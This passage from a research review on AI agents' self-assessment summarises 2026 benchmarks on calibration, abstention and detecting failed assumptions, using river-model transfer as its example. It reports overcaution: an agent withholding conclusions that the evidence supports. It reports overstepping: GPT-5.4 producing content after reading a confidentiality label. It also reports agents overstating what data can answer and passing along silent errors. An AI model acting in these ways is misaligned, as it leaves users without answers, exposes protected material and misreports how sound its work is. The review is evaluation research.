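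Another approach is to look up how similar tasks turned out. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), this worked best where failure was silent. On a set of app-based tasks in which failed runs look clean, it reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with an average AUROC of 0.72 for the models' stated confidence. Both approaches depend on past outcomes, so they have the same weakness as a feature-based selector if the new region is unlike the old ones.

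### Why task success is a different question

In all of these estimates, the agent predicts whether it will succeed at the task it was given, not whether its method will transfer. In the coding studies, success means passing a set of tests. Similarly, if the task is to calibrate a river model to an NSE above 0.7, an agent that gives itself a 95% chance and reaches 0.75 has made a good prediction, even though the model may still fail in the next valley.

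Suppose an agent calibrates models for 100 ungauged basins and predicts, for each one, whether the model will do well on the gauged rivers it borrows from. Its predictions could perfectly separate the successes from the failures on those rivers, while the agent does no better than chance at predicting whether the model works in the ungauged basin. Conversely, an agent that greatly overestimates its programming ability may still know that a model with no snow component is the wrong choice for the Alps.

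Results on task success are therefore only indirect evidence about transfer. They show that agents' self-assessments are often unreliable even when the task is familiar and a test can show whether the answer is correct.

### Noticing that an assumption fails

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents notice a failed assumption. It gave 12 data-analysis agents artificial datasets with stories about how the data arose, and asked them about cause and effect. Some questions could not be answered with any amount of such data, so the correct response was to abstain.

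One hypothetical example concerns the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. Farmers with permeable soil are more likely to irrigate, and permeable soil also erodes less, but nobody has measured the soil's permeability. Comparing irrigated and dry fields therefore mixes the effect of irrigation with that of the soil, and more rows of the same data won't separate them. An agent can still calculate a difference and report it with a narrow margin of error.

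The agents almost always worked out correctly from the story which variables affected which. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that a question could be answered from the data when it couldn't. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 96% of the pass-or-fail tasks on a realistic exam and 90% on a harder one. The weakest model passed 59% and 47%.

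These agents had help that a hydrologist's agent may lack. The story described the relevant causes, including the unmeasured ones, and the answer format included an option to abstain. The study also didn't test a fitted model in a new region or period.

Agents can also be too cautious. *NIBench* (2026) asked agents whether brain-imaging data supported a claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a definite answer to 18 undetermined claims and withheld a conclusion 11 times when the evidence supported one. GPT-6 Astra once called a claim undetermined because there were few events, although its own 95% confidence interval lay entirely on one side of no effect. A user can't fix both kinds of error by telling the agent to be more cautious.

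Some problems are in the data itself. *AgentCheck* (2026) fed agents tool results that were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, and all five agents did worst in this category. When asked for India's current population, three of them gave the figure from an old census, even though the result included the census year. An agent could use out-of-date climate attributes for a river in the same way. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), a data-analysis agent repeatedly checked its own work but still left silent errors. One operation produced a tidy table of 25 wrongly matched rows.

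Other tests check whether an agent notices that a task is outside a tool's scope. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) asked a molecule-design agent ten such questions, including a request for a metal-organic framework, a porous crystal. The agent seldom recognised that its tools didn't cover the requested type of molecule, yet its answers scored well for clarity and relevance. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave six models written procedures and 53 tasks that shared a procedure's topic but didn't need it. The models that were best at following applicable procedures tended to be worse at ignoring those that didn't apply. Similarly, an agent with an excellent river-modelling toolkit might use it on a river the toolkit doesn't suit.

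### Acting on a warning

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of everyday office and travel tasks. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but in one a single change makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law, but the official register lists the 2025 version as approved. The agent should then refuse or ask. It gets credit for a pair only if it completes the unchanged task and stops on the changed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

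The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped on 59% of those they shouldn't have. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't meaningfully better at stopping. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. All the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

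In the categories where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had returned evidence of the problem. Only some transcripts show whether the agent overlooked the evidence or ignored it. In one, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. A rule that blocks the next step might have helped in that case, but a more sensitive detector wouldn't have.

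An agent may also fail to prepare for a change of regime. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had agents run a simulated company for 132 months, with conditions turning from good to bad around months 40 to 60. A human player built more than $150 million in cash before the downturn. Only one model, Qwen3.5-9B, built a comparable reserve and survived. Most of the others stayed near their initial $15 million, and most failures came when conditions worsened.

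### What fixed selectors imply about agents

Most of the evidence on wrong choices comes from fixed rules, such as keeping the model with the best validation score. It applies fully to an agent that sees only the calibration and validation data. Call these data D, and let g(D) be the model the agent chooses. Suppose that two different rivers are both consistent with D:

| | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
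|---|---|---|
| River 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| River 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Since D is the same in both cases, so is g(D), and the agent has a regret of 0.20 on one of the rivers. If the two rivers are equally likely, its expected regret is 0.10 whichever model it picks. Better reasoning can't reduce this, because D contains nothing that distinguishes the rivers. The agent will also state the same confidence for both. Checks that use only inputs have a similar limit.

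But an agent can also read a site description S and choose g(D, S), which may differ between the rivers. If S mentions deep winter snow, the agent can use its scientific knowledge to reject a model without a snow component, even if that model scored best on snow-free rivers. It can calibrate on the wet years and test on the dry ones, or hold out a whole region. It can also ask for a few flow measurements on days when the two models predict different flows. An ordinary selector does these things only if someone has programmed it to. The hydrological results therefore show how an agent is likely to fail if it adds no information, but they don't limit how well an agent can do if it adds some.

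The extra information also has limits. A model cannot be tested on dry years if the record has none, and a site description may leave out the one fact that matters. Scientific knowledge can mislead too. The established models that Spieler and Schütze tested had no clear advantage over automatically generated ones.

An agent with more freedom can also make more kinds of mistakes, such as scoring its candidates on different data splits. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that the loss from choosing the wrong candidate grows with the number of different validation methods used to score the candidates.

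### What agents do without being asked

The argument for agents depends on whether they seek this extra information without being told to, and the evidence on this is limited. *Building to the Test* (2026) examined whether two coding agents would test the software they built in the way its users would use it. In 18 runs, neither agent did so unprompted. The study covers only one software task, but the habit the agents lacked is close to the one a hydrologist needs, which is to test a model under the conditions of its intended use.

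The agent that Fang and colleagues tested wrote acceptance criteria in advance only when its harness required a research design. For the question about basins not used in training, its criteria required the improvement to hold across ten sets of hyperparameters and three random seeds. That rules out a lucky run but doesn't require the improvement to hold in basins drier or steeper than the training basins. The agent had been asked in which basins the new model did worse, so a breakdown by basin would also have been prompted.

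In the most encouraging case, from the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, Claude Opus 5.0 searched for public datasets without being prompted. But it knew that hidden data would decide its score, which was a strong hint that the available data might not be enough. It would not get this hint from a user who simply asks for the flow of a river.

A direct test could use paired tasks, as *AgentAbstain* does. The agent would get the same gauged rivers and request twice, once for a familiar basin and once for a basin where its best-scoring model fails. The site description would contain a clue to the failure, but the request wouldn't mention transfer. Evaluators could record separately whether the agent lowered its estimate of success, whether it identified the failed assumption, and whether it changed the model, asked for measurements or declined to give a number.
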